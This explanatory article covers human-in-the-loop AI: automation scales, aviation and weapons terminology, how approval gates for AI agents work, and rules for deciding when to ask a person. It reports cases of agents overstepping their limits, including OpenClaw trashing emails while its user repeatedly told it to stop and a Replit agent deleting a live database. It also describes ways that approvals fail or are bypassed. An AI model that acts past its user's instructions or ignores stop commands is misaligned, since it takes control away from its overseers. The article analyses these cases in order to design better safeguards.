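# Human-in-the-loop AI: systems that need a person's confirmation before they act

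## What the phrase means: a person who approves, supervises or has no role

Human-in-the-loop AI proposes an action and cannot carry it out until a person confirms it. This is common today in AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to take actions such as running a command, sending an email or making a payment. The question of how much a machine should do before a person approves is older than these agents. Engineers studied it for undersea robots in the 1970s and for airliners around 1990, and human rights groups took it up for weapons in the 2010s.

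Two related phrases describe systems with less human control. A human-on-the-loop system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. A human-out-of-the-loop system acts without anyone in a position to approve or stop the action. "In" and "on" are easy to confuse because both kinds of system can show a person the same screen, with a description of an action and a button.

Confirmation and supervision differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A system that needs confirmation does not act, while a supervised system acts unless somebody stops it. This distinction does not apply when no person has a role. Asking who can say no is a less useful test, because an attentive person with enough time can prevent a bad action under either arrangement. The difference appears when the person is away, busy, slow or undecided.

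### Two hundred emails

Suppose an agent tidying a mailbox finds 200 emails more than five years old and proposes to delete them. Its user has just gone to lunch.

Under confirmation, the software holds the proposal (the specific action, with its exact details) and runs nothing until the user responds. An hour later, the 200 emails are still in the mailbox. When she comes back, she can approve the deletion, exclude the eleven messages that contain tax receipts, or reject it entirely. Waiting is usually safer, but it can still cause harm. If the mailbox was full, new mail may have bounced while she ate.

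Under supervision, the same agent could display a notice that deletion will start in sixty seconds, with a button to cancel. This is a veto window, a limited time in which a person can cancel an action that will otherwise run. If the user is in the canteen for those sixty seconds, the agent deletes her tax receipts with the other emails. A one-day window would cover her lunch break but not a two-week holiday. A longer window makes it more likely that she sees the notice in time, but the deletion still goes ahead if she doesn't respond. Supervision can also work without advance notice. The agent might start immediately, deleting one email per second while displaying a stop button. A user who returns after ninety seconds and presses it saves 110 of the 200 emails.

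When a person has no role, the agent deletes the emails, and perhaps logs the deletion, whether or not the user is at her desk. She may discover the loss a week later and recover the messages, if her mail service keeps deleted items that long. That would be useful, but it does not give her any part in the decision to delete.

### The ten-level scale

The usual source for these distinctions is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Sheridan and Verplank of the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It reviewed how people remotely operate vehicles, mechanical arms and sensors on the seabed. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the pair did not believe anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefit from partial automation.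 Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that their scale of automation was also a response to the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not.

The original table was three pages long. Most later writers use a condensed list, which is paraphrased in the first two columns below. The third column applies the do-nothing test and is not part of the scale.

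| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Nothing runs |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing runs |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing runs |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing runs |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The action does not run |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time to veto, then acts | The action runs when the time is up |
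| 7 | Acts, then necessarily informs the person | The action runs |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action runs |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The action runs |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action runs |

Level 5 is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, because the computer acts only if the person approves. At levels 1 to 4 nothing runs without an answer either, but there the computer at most suggests actions and the person carries them out. A designer could turn a level 5 system into a level 6 system, which has a veto window, by changing a few lines of code, but the computer would then act if the person didn't answer.

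Level 7 is harder to place. For a single action, it belongs with the systems in which no person has a role, because the report arrives after the action is complete. In a series of actions, a person can still stop the later ones. If the mailbox agent deletes 200 emails in batches of ten and reports after each batch, a user at her desk loses the first ten but can save the other 190. She is therefore supervising the series, even though she had no say over its first step. At level 10, she would get no report, and the agent would continue even if she objected.

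The wording of level 6 has also changed. In the 1978 version, parts of which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list gives the human "a restricted time to veto". In both versions the action runs by default, but a person with plenty of time can read the proposal, check something and think, while a person with a restricted time may only be able to react by reflex. The do-nothing test classes both versions the same way and does not measure how good the supervision is.

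Sheridan kept revising the scale. The version in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for air traffic controllers and pilots, has nine levels. It drops the level at which the computer decides whether to inform anyone, and levels 5, 6 and 7 keep their old meanings. Sheridan also writes there that whether to stay in the loop "is not a binary choice". This is plainly right about how much work the computer does, since it can offer twenty options or one, and report a lot or a little. But the default is binary, because a proposal that nobody answers either runs or does not.

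### Consent and exception in the cockpit

In aviation, Billings (1991) makes the same distinction in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA study of how automation affects flight crews, but uses the terms management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation works by itself towards goals the pilots set, but needs their consent before starting each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, it does everything the flight requires unless a pilot objects.

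Billings's example of consent is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot takes an enabling action. He knew of no earlier aircraft with the consent principle built in. The A320 also has a function with almost no human role. Its flight control computers keep the bank angle and certain other values within fixed limits, which the pilots can exceed only by switching off parts of the system or flying below its cutoff values. Billings calls this autonomous operation, meaning that it requires no attention or management from the crew.

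Billings suggests one could argue that pilots of older aircraft consent even to yaw damping, an automatic correction of the aircraft's side-to-side swing, because they can disable it. By the do-nothing test this is a mistake, because a yaw damper that runs until somebody turns it off is management by exception. Sellers and users of software make the same argument when they treat the existence of an off switch as approval of everything the software does while it is running.

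*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, in which automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit agreement. The reason pilots gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not very critical. These are stated preferences, not measurements of how well either method works, but they suggest that experienced operators do not want one arrangement for everything. Billings favoured consent as a way of keeping pilots involved, provided it was informed, but he thought researchers still had to find out how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory".

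### In, on and out of the loop: the vocabulary of weapons

The three "loop" phrases owe much of their currency to the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts robotic weapons by human involvement. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input or interaction. (The US Defense Department's directive of the same year has its own terms for the last two, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matches to these.)

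"In the loop" is broader here than at level 5 of the older scale. It covers remote-controlled drones, which fire on a person's command, as well as weapons that propose a target and wait for approval. Neither fires unless a person acts, but only the second kind gives that person a proposal to check.

Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference, which the do-nothing test alone would not do. It does not put the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, in that class. It calls such defences automatic, a step short of full autonomy. But it does report doubts about how much the operator's supervision of the C-RAM is worth. It quotes the military writer Peter W. Singer, who says that the operator really has only a veto and must decide within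 half a second whether to use it. Hardly anyone can form a judgment that quickly, so it seems fair to say that such a person has no role, despite nominally supervising the system. Wherever a person has a limited time to veto an action, the test should therefore also cover whether someone who was paying attention could have used the veto.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted the 1978 scale to weapons and reduced it to five levels. In the version in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), a person deliberates about the target before any attack at level 1 and chooses from the program's list of targets at level 2. At level 3 the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At level 4 the person has a limited time to veto the attack, and at level 5 the program attacks without human involvement. Between levels 3 and 4 the default changes from waiting for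 approval to acting without it, as it does between levels 5 and 6 of the original scale.

Some critics consider that change in the default reason enough to reject level 4. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), uses the same numbering and calls the level unacceptable. One objection is that a short veto period leaves the person no room for doubt. The other is that letting an attack go ahead unless somebody intervenes reverses the presumptions that protect civilians under international humanitarian law, and this would be true even if the veto period were long.

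Still, a system that does nothing until a person confirms is protected against mistaken actions but not missed ones. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends a recommended response to an operator, who, according to Human Rights Watch, must decide at once whether to give the command to fire. If the operator hesitates, no interceptor is launched at the incoming rocket.

### Other things people call human-in-the-loop

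Outside these debates the phrase has several older or looser meanings, and in some of them nobody approves anything.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to the people who help build a model. They label photographs, correct transcripts, or judge which of two answers is better, and developers train the model on the results. These people can have a large influence on what the model later does. But they do this work before the model is in use, and they have no role in approving the actions it later proposes, such as deleting 200 emails.

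In engineering and military training, a human-in-the-loop simulation is one in which a real person takes part, such as a pilot in a flight simulator or an air traffic controller directing simulated aircraft to try out a new procedure. Its purpose is to see how the person behaves, and it may not involve any AI.

Companies also use the phrase for review after the fact, where an employee reads a sample of last week's decisions and reverses the bad ones. In customer service it can mean that a chatbot passes difficult conversations to a member of staff. The chatbot often chooses which conversations to pass on, and it handles the rest without anyone's approval.

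All this makes the phrase unreliable as a description of a product. A company that sells software for paying suppliers' invoices might advertise it as human-in-the-loop because clerks labelled ten thousand old invoices to train the model, or because accountants worked through simulated invoices in a trial. The phrase could also mean that an auditor looks at fifty payments a month, that a supervisor has four hours to cancel each payment, or that no payment is made until somebody approves it. A buyer can find out whether the software needs confirmation by asking what happens to new invoices when nobody is in the accounts department. If the invoices wait, it does. In all the other cases the software pays them, including any that aren't genuine.

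### Why the label belongs to an action

A single label may not describe a whole product, because the person's role can differ from one action to another. A mailbox agent, for example, could search and read email without asking, archive newsletters unless its user objects within ten minutes, and delete a message only after the user confirms. The user might set this up through standing rules, which are decisions made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a type of action. The user would be out of the loop for searching, on the loop for archiving and in the loop for deleting.

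Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the 1978 table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", so it was not meant for whole products. Later researchers applied it to entire systems of people and machines, and Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Critics also complained that the scale did not tell designers which level to choose. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the original paper was never meant to do so.

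Sheridan helped to fix part of this problem. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each of these four stages can have its own level of automation. The mailbox agent gathers the emails and checks their age on its own, and the user is involved only at the end, when she confirms the deletion.

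It matters that the person comes in late, because what she knows about the action comes from steps she had no part in. Johnson and colleagues ask whether a machine is really working at a low level of autonomy if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. For example, a user who sees a list headed "200 old emails" can stop the deletion, but she cannot easily tell that the agent has misread the dates on thirty of them.

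Whether a person is in the loop also depends on how much each approval covers. Johnson and colleagues similarly observe that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. A user can approve each deletion separately, approve the batch of 200, or approve the instruction "tidy my mailbox" and leave the rest to the agent. In the last case, she has confirmed a plan but is out of the loop for any particular email. Under management by consent in the cockpit, pilots likewise agree to the descent, not to each movement of the control surfaces.

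A machine's label can also change with its operating mode. South Korea began testing a sentry robot, the SGR-1, along its border with the North in 2010. Human Rights Watch reported that the robot could detect people by itself but could not fire its machine gun without a human command, which made it an in-the-loop weapon. According to an engineering journal cited in the same report, the robot also had an automatic mode in which it could decide for itself whether to fire.

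## How an approval gate works, step by step

An approval gate is the software that holds a proposal until a person approves, changes or rejects it. Suppose the finance manager of a small firm asks an agent to send the September accounts to the firm's auditor. The agent finds a spreadsheet, looks up an address outside the firm and proposes to email the file there. The manager sees one question on her screen, but the gate does several other things before and after it, and a mistake in any of them can make her answer worthless.

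### From request to question

A language model only produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and the details, such as an email's recipient, subject and attachment. Separate software reads the request and runs the tool, and an approval gate adds a check between the request and the action. In LangChain's standard gate for developers who build agents, the check comes after the model has finished its response and before any tool runs.

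The gate first compares the request with its standing rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a setup in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and everything else goes to a person. A rule can also depend on the details of a request. With LangChain's gate, a developer could require approval only for email to outside addresses, so that the manager's messages to her own staff go out without approval.

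The order in which the software checks the rules matters too. Suppose the firm has one rule that allows all email and another that requires the manager's approval for email to outsiders. The proposal to send the accounts matches both. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, so the manager would be asked. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask, so it would send the accounts without asking. A firm that moved its rules from Claude Code to Docker's software could lose its gate on outside email without changing what any rule was meant to do.

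If the rules require a person's confirmation, the gate pauses the run and saves its state, including the pending request. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers, explains how to store a paused run in a database, shut the program down and load it again when the answer arrives. This makes it practical to wait for days, and it makes the default very reliable because no program is running that could send the file. The pause doesn't always cover every action the agent requested. In a newer mode of LangChain's gate, an agent that requests three actions at once can carry out the one that needs no review while the other two wait.

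The gate then displays the request. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, shows details including the command with its arguments, the folder it would run in and the machine that would run it. To check the email with the accounts, the manager would need to see at least the full address and the file name, which a prompt that read only "Allow this email?" would leave out.

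### From answer to action

OpenClaw lets the approver allow an action once, always allow it, or deny it. LangChain lets the approver approve, edit or reject it. If the manager notices that the agent has picked up the auditor's old address, she can correct it and send the email. With only a yes or no, she would have to reject the proposal and explain why. LangChain advises approvers to keep their edits small, because a large change can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. By default, its software also adds a note to the result telling the model that a reviewer replaced the request.

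After the manager approves an action, the gate should confirm that the action about to run is the same one. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a strict way to do this, in which an approval service signs a short-lived pass that works once, for one exact action. In its example, a team finishes a report before the release time. The file, destination and sending account are already settled, so the service can review the request early. At the release time, the gate checks that the request still matches the approved one, that the approval is still valid and that the pass is unused.

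*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026), a software developer's guide, adds two precautions. The gate should check again at this point that the approver has the right to do what she approved, because people's roles can change while a request sits in a queue. It should also keep a record of the requests it has carried out and refuse to run one twice. Otherwise a double-click, or a retry after a lost connection, could send the accounts a second time or, more seriously, repeat a payment.

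Then the email tool runs, its result goes back to the model, and the gate logs the answer. Holloran recommends recording who approved what and when. Developers who use OpenAI's toolkit have to set this up themselves.

If the manager rejects the proposal, the tool does not run, and the model receives a message in place of the tool's result. OpenAI's toolkit sends a standard message unless the developer's software supplies another. Holloran suggests giving a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total" for a refund, so that the model can correct the mistake or explain it to the user instead of repeating the request. In Claude Code, answering "No" generally ends the agent's turn unless the user adds a comment, in which case the model receives the comment and continues working.

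An approver who adds a comment to a "Yes" may wrongly expect the model to read it before the action runs. Claude Code runs the action first and then passes the comment to the model. If the manager approved the email this way and added "but take out the salaries sheet", the auditor would have the salaries before the model received her condition. LangChain documents a similar problem with "respond", the fourth answer its gate accepts. This answer is meant for tools that ask the user a question, and the model receives the reply as the result of a successful action. If the manager used it to refuse the email, the email would not be sent, but the model might then tell her colleagues that the auditor has the accounts.

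### Why an instruction to ask is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her email. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she wrote, was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier conversation to make room for more, and the condensed version left out her instruction.

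The agent began moving old emails to the trash. Yue's screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it to stop at 6:01 and 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

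Yue had asked for confirmation before action, but her request existed only as text in the model's conversation, and no software between the model and her mailbox held the deletions until she answered. Yan (2026) cites the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. OpenClaw has a gate for commands, and the deletions in the screenshot were commands. If such a command needs approval and no approval screen is available, OpenClaw denies it by default. A rule requiring approval for those commands would have held them even after the model lost the instruction.

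Instructions can fail even when the model hasn't forgotten them. A model that decides for itself when to ask can misjudge a harmful action as harmless, and text in an email or a web page can lead it to ignore what its user said. Holloran compares instructions with an "if" statement, ordinary code that runs after the model has made its request and that no argument can override. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where written instructions influence what the model tries to do but the surrounding software controls what it may do. Instructions are still useful because a model that follows them proposes fewer bad actions, but they can't be the final safeguard.

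Products do not always make this clear to their users. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fourteen had some way to write policies for the agent, and they count five of these in which a policy feature relies on the model to obey written text. They consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. A product can have both such a feature and a real gate, as Claude Code does, and a user who types "always ask before deleting" into the wrong one is making a request that the product does not enforce.

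### What designers can vary

Fifteen of the 21 products pause for a person's approval while the agent is working. Wang and colleagues compare them along six dimensions, shown here with some of their examples. Most of the products are agents for writing software.

| Dimension | What the designer decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the person approves | A terminal command (Manus), a plan (Devin), a change to a file (Claude Code), wider access (Gemini CLI) |
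| Granularity | How much one answer covers | One command (Cursor), one plan (Devin), a whole session (Copilot CLI) |
| Trigger | When the agent pauses | Before every action (Gemini CLI's restricted mode), or when an action would reach outside a closed-off work area, known as a sandbox (Codex) |
| Options | Which answers the person can give | Allow or deny (ChatGPT Actions), the same with a choice to remember the answer (Claude Code), approve, edit or reject (LangChain) |
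| Fatigue mitigation | How the product cuts the number of questions | Remembered answers (Claude Code), automatic approval inside the sandbox (Codex), no questions at all (Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode) |
| Information shown | What the person sees | A bare question (ChatGPT Actions), the raw command (Claude Code), a summary with details on demand (GitHub Copilot) |

The finance manager agrees to very different things depending on whether she approves an action, a plan or a permission. An action is a single step, such as sending this file to this address. A plan covers several steps, such as exporting the September figures, checking them and emailing them to the auditor. A permission could let the agent email anyone at the auditor's firm. A plan needs one answer where separate actions might need a dozen, and it is easier to read than a series of commands. But the spreadsheet doesn't exist yet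 when she approves the plan, so she can't check what is in it. Devin, a coding agent, deals with this by asking for approval twice, first of the plan and then of the finished code. A permission leaves even more open than a plan because it covers emails that nobody has thought of yet.

Choosing "Don't ask again" turns approval of one action into a continuing permission, whose scope varies by product. In Claude Code, a remembered approval to run a command applies to future sessions in the same project, while a remembered approval to change files lasts only until the session ends. It offers to remember an answer only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. OpenAI's toolkit lets an application remember an approval for every later use of the same tool in that run. If the manager's approval of the email to the auditor worked that way, the agent could then send the same spreadsheet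 to a stranger without asking her.

Wang and colleagues say that remembering a user's approvals is the most common way to reduce the number of questions an agent asks, and the least secure in the long term, because each approval adds to what the agent may do and users rarely revoke any. The design does make permissions accumulate. It is plausible that users rarely revoke them, but Wang and colleagues did no user studies.

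Designers also have to decide whose approval the gate should accept. In Holloran's example, a support worker approves a $5,000 refund that she has no authority to issue. If the gate accepts her click, she and the agent can together do something her employer allows neither of them to do alone. In a larger firm, the right approver may not be the person who gave the agent its task, so the gate needs a way to find and identify that approver.

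A gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In LangChain's newer mode, the request stays pending, and the action runs whenever somebody approves it. A sample workflow from Cloudflare waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense. OpenClaw denies a request if nobody answers within the time limit. Any gate with a time limit has to do the same, because otherwise it would become a veto window, in which the action runs unless someone objects.

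### PegasusAI Studio

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval gate in PegasusAI Studio, a website scientists use to run large computations on shared machines, where mistakes can use up other people's resources. AI agents write the programs, submit them and diagnose failures. The agents can work at three levels. At "assist", they only propose changes, which the user carries out. At "approve", the default, they make changes themselves but need confirmation for some. At "autopilot", they act without confirmation.

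At the default level, an agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because its own settings are stored there and it might otherwise change its own permissions. Submitting a computation also requires approval every time, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. In terms of the six dimensions, the trigger depends on where a change is made and what it starts, and allowing free edits inside the project reduces the number of approval requests.

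Every agent runs under its user's identity and has no access that the user lacks. The user can therefore approve an agent's actions, because she could have done them by hand. However, the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, records a job submitted by an agent as the user's, so its record alone does not show which of them submitted it. Studio keeps the text of conversations and commands only if the user agrees.

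Thareja and colleagues describe how an agent repaired a computation to reconstruct the first images of the black hole M87. The computation had failed twice because three of the four software packages it needed were missing. The agent traced the fault, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. The third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. This shows that an agent with an approval gate can still be useful for long technical work. It is little evidence that the gate protects users, since the agent's proposals were good. Studio's users have so far been mainly its developers and their collaborators, who are unusually well placed to judge what an agent proposes.

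### How approvals go wrong

People sometimes set out to deceive an approver, but a gate can also fail when everyone involved means well.

The action can change after a person approves it and before it runs. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten software systems for running agents and could measure in eight how tightly an approval was tied to the action. In four of those eight, the action could still change after approval, for example because of an add-on or an altered conversation history. They also built a gate that ties each approval to one exact action. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 test attacks, the gate stopped every attempt to swap in a different action, reuse an approval or extend it to cover more, whereas every such attempt succeeded without that tie.

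A rejection can get lost in the same interval. When a run resumes, LangChain's gate checks again whether the request needs a person's approval. If it no longer does, the gate ignores the person's answer, even a rejection, and runs the action. Suppose the firm's rule is to ask about any address that isn't in its contact list. The manager rejects the email because the address looks wrong. Before the run resumes, a colleague adds that address to the list, so the agent sends the accounts. LangChain tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same request, which excludes rules that depend on a list people can edit.

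Circumstances may change after approval even if the request stays the same. The manager approves "september.xlsx" on Monday for release on Wednesday, and on Tuesday somebody adds the salaries to it. The file name and the address still match, so a gate can catch the change only if it also compares the file's contents with what she approved. The agent's software may also change during a long wait. OpenAI advises developers to save a version number with each paused run so that they can resume it with the matching code.

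An approval can also cover more than the person understood. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that lets an agent run any command that starts with `devbox run`. Devbox runs other commands, so a user who wanted to stop being asked about routine tests has also allowed a command that deletes every file in the folder. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a development task. They trace the loss to the agent's configuration, which gave it write access to live data that the task did not need.

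Finally, some actions never reach the gate. According to the Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, approval settings do not work for commands that run in a hosted environment, on a remote machine instead of the developer's own. Rules that match the wording of a command also miss some commands. Anthropic points out that a rule against `git push`, which uploads code, does not catch the same command with an option inserted in the middle, and it tells users not to treat such rules as a security boundary. The finance manager's firm might require approval for every email to an outsider but let the agent run commands that connect to the internet. The agent could then upload the accounts to a website without asking for her approval. Anthropic's remedy is a sandbox that allows connections only to listed addresses, which blocks the upload whatever command the agent uses.

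## Deciding which actions need confirmation

An approval gate can hold every action an agent proposes or only some of them. The finance manager would want to check an email that sends her firm's accounts to an outsider, but not each folder the agent opens while it looks for the spreadsheet. Designers usually decide by asking whether someone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, whether it affects other people, and how sure the agent is about what its user wants.

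### The usual criteria

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI systems that write, defend and test software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". If an agent moves a manager's email to the wrong folder, she loses the minute it takes to move it back. If it sends the accounts to a stranger, she can't get them back. Reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. The framework allows a security system to disconnect a company's server without a person's approval only if automatic restoration exists and somebody has tested it.

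The size of the possible harm matters too. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of critical steps include deleting a database and paying more than a set amount. Software can easily check a payment against a limit, but twenty payments just below the limit would all pass without approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that the software coordinating a group of agents should also be able to trigger a review when costs accumulate.

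Effects on other people are often harder to reverse than effects on the user's files, because the user can restore a file but can't make a customer forget an email. For this reason, Yan classifies agents' tools partly by whether they affect only the user's environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Yan separately records how sensitive the data is. A user may not want an agent to read a bank statement, even though reading it changes nothing.

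When an agent is unsure what the user wants, it should ask for clarification rather than approval. If the firm has two auditors, asking which one the manager means is faster than finding out through a yes-or-no prompt just before the email goes out. *Agent-Native Applications* separates requests for approval of a serious action from requests to clarify a goal, which can keep an agent from doing a lot of work on the wrong task.

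These criteria can also show when a question is unnecessary. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of whether models stop background agents at the right moments, tells the models that a "commit point" alone is not enough reason to ask a person. They should ask if the action is, for example, external, destructive, sensitive or costly, or if confidence is low. They should let the agent continue if the action is internal, reversible, free and well supported by current evidence.

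*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines an action's reversibility and size into a single score for GuardedAct, a system that repairs failures in online services. Each type of action has a reversibility between 0 and 1, from 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration to 0.10 for a restart. The action's size is its estimated effect divided by the largest effect among the actions under consideration. The score is 1 − size × (1 − reversibility), and by default a person reviews any action that scores below 0.6. A restart with half the largest estimated effect scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person reviews it. Restoring a configuration never scores below 0.90, so it runs without review.

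This score's weakness is that it measures an action's size relative to the available candidates. If restarting one unimportant machine is the only option, its size is 1 and a person must confirm it. A restart of an important system would run automatically if another candidate's effect were three times as large. Estimating the loss in dollars would avoid this problem.

A company under attack may need to block traffic within seconds, before anyone can confirm the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that a named person decide in advance which reversible actions the system may take without confirmation in such cases, and that people audit a sample afterwards. If an action falls outside those limits and there is no time to ask, the system may not take it. The framework also allows more autonomy when an independent check exists, such as a reliable software test, and less when an attacker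 could influence the information the system acts on.

### Why a gate should not ask about everything

Asking about every action avoids the work of sorting them, but it may be less safe than it seems because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans they were shown. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless actions, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Too many prompts can also lead users to turn them off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

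*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a simulation to explore how fatigue might change the best policy. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, each request made the reviewer 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. The actions came from a list of 125 that a coding agent might take. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The system asked the reviewer about every action whose score reached a threshold.

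| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The assumption about fatigue leads directly to the conclusion that asking less works better, as Turan acknowledges. The percentages are also a poor guide for designers. Turan considered 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, but most requests in ordinary use are harmless, so the best share of actions to ask about would probably be much lower.

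Turan also had a language model judge the same actions in three roles. It rated 45 of them safe as the "cautious" reviewer and 87 as the "pragmatic" one. Although the reviewers were simulated, the result makes it plausible that two managers in the same firm would disagree about which actions need confirmation. Putting numbers on the criteria at least lets them see where they disagree.

### A rule for when to ask

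Whether a question is worth asking depends on six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposal is harmful | 0.001 |
| L | Loss if a harmful proposal runs | $5,000 |
| B | Benefit if a harmless proposal runs | $20 |
| c | Catch rate, the share of harmful proposals the approver rejects | 0.5 |
| f | False rejection rate, the share of harmless proposals the approver rejects | 0 |
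| k | Cost of asking, including the approver's time and the delay | $0.30 |

If the agent acts without asking, the average result is (1 − p)·B − p·L. If it asks, a harmless action runs only if the approver doesn't wrongly reject it, a harmful one runs only if she misses it, and the question costs k. The average result is then (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − c)·L − k. Subtracting the first result from the second shows that asking beats acting when:

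**p·c·L > (1 − p)·f·B + k**

The left side is the loss the approver prevents on average. The right side is the benefit lost when she rejects harmless proposals, plus the cost of asking her.

In the example, the left side is 0.001 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $2.50, and the right side is $0.30. The agent should ask, even though 999 of every 1,000 questions are about harmless actions and the approver misses half of the harmful ones. Over 1,000 proposals, the questions cost $300 and prevent an average of $2,500 in losses.

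The rule needs only a rough estimate of p. With the other values fixed, asking is worthwhile if more than about 1 proposal in 8,300 is harmful, if the loss is above $600, or if the catch rate is above 6%. Testers in an experiment for Anthropic caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate a 30-cent question would still prevent 68 cents of losses.

False rejections can reverse the result, because far more proposals are harmless than harmful. Suppose a harmless action is worth $100 and the approver wrongly rejects 5% of harmless actions. The right side rises to about $5.30, more than twice the $2.50 she saves, so the agent should act without asking. Even when the possible loss is $5,000, an approver who often blocks good work can cost more than the mistakes she prevents.

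The gate can also block the action, and blocking has a value of zero. With the values in the table, asking is best when the chance of harm is between about 1 in 8,300 and 1 in 130. Below that range, the agent should act without asking. Above it, the gate should block the proposal, because an approver who misses half of the harmful proposals would let too much damage through. If she caught 90% of them, asking would be best up to about 1 in 26. It is therefore reasonable to send riskier proposals to a better approver.

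The rule assumes a fixed catch rate, but the rate may fall as questions accumulate. In Turan's simulation, one extra question to a tired reviewer lowers the catch rate on each later question by 2 percentage points. With the losses above, that costs 0.001 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $0.10 per later question. If ten more questions follow, the extra question adds $1 in expected losses to the 30 cents. A designer who considers each type of action separately will therefore tend to ask for confirmation too often.

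Averages are also a poor guide to losses the user couldn't survive. The rule treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 as equal to a certain loss of $5, which is reasonable for a firm that can absorb the $5,000. If a mistake would bankrupt the firm or injure someone, the designer should set L much higher than the repair bill or require confirmation whatever the estimate of p.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

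*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analysed the same three choices for LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

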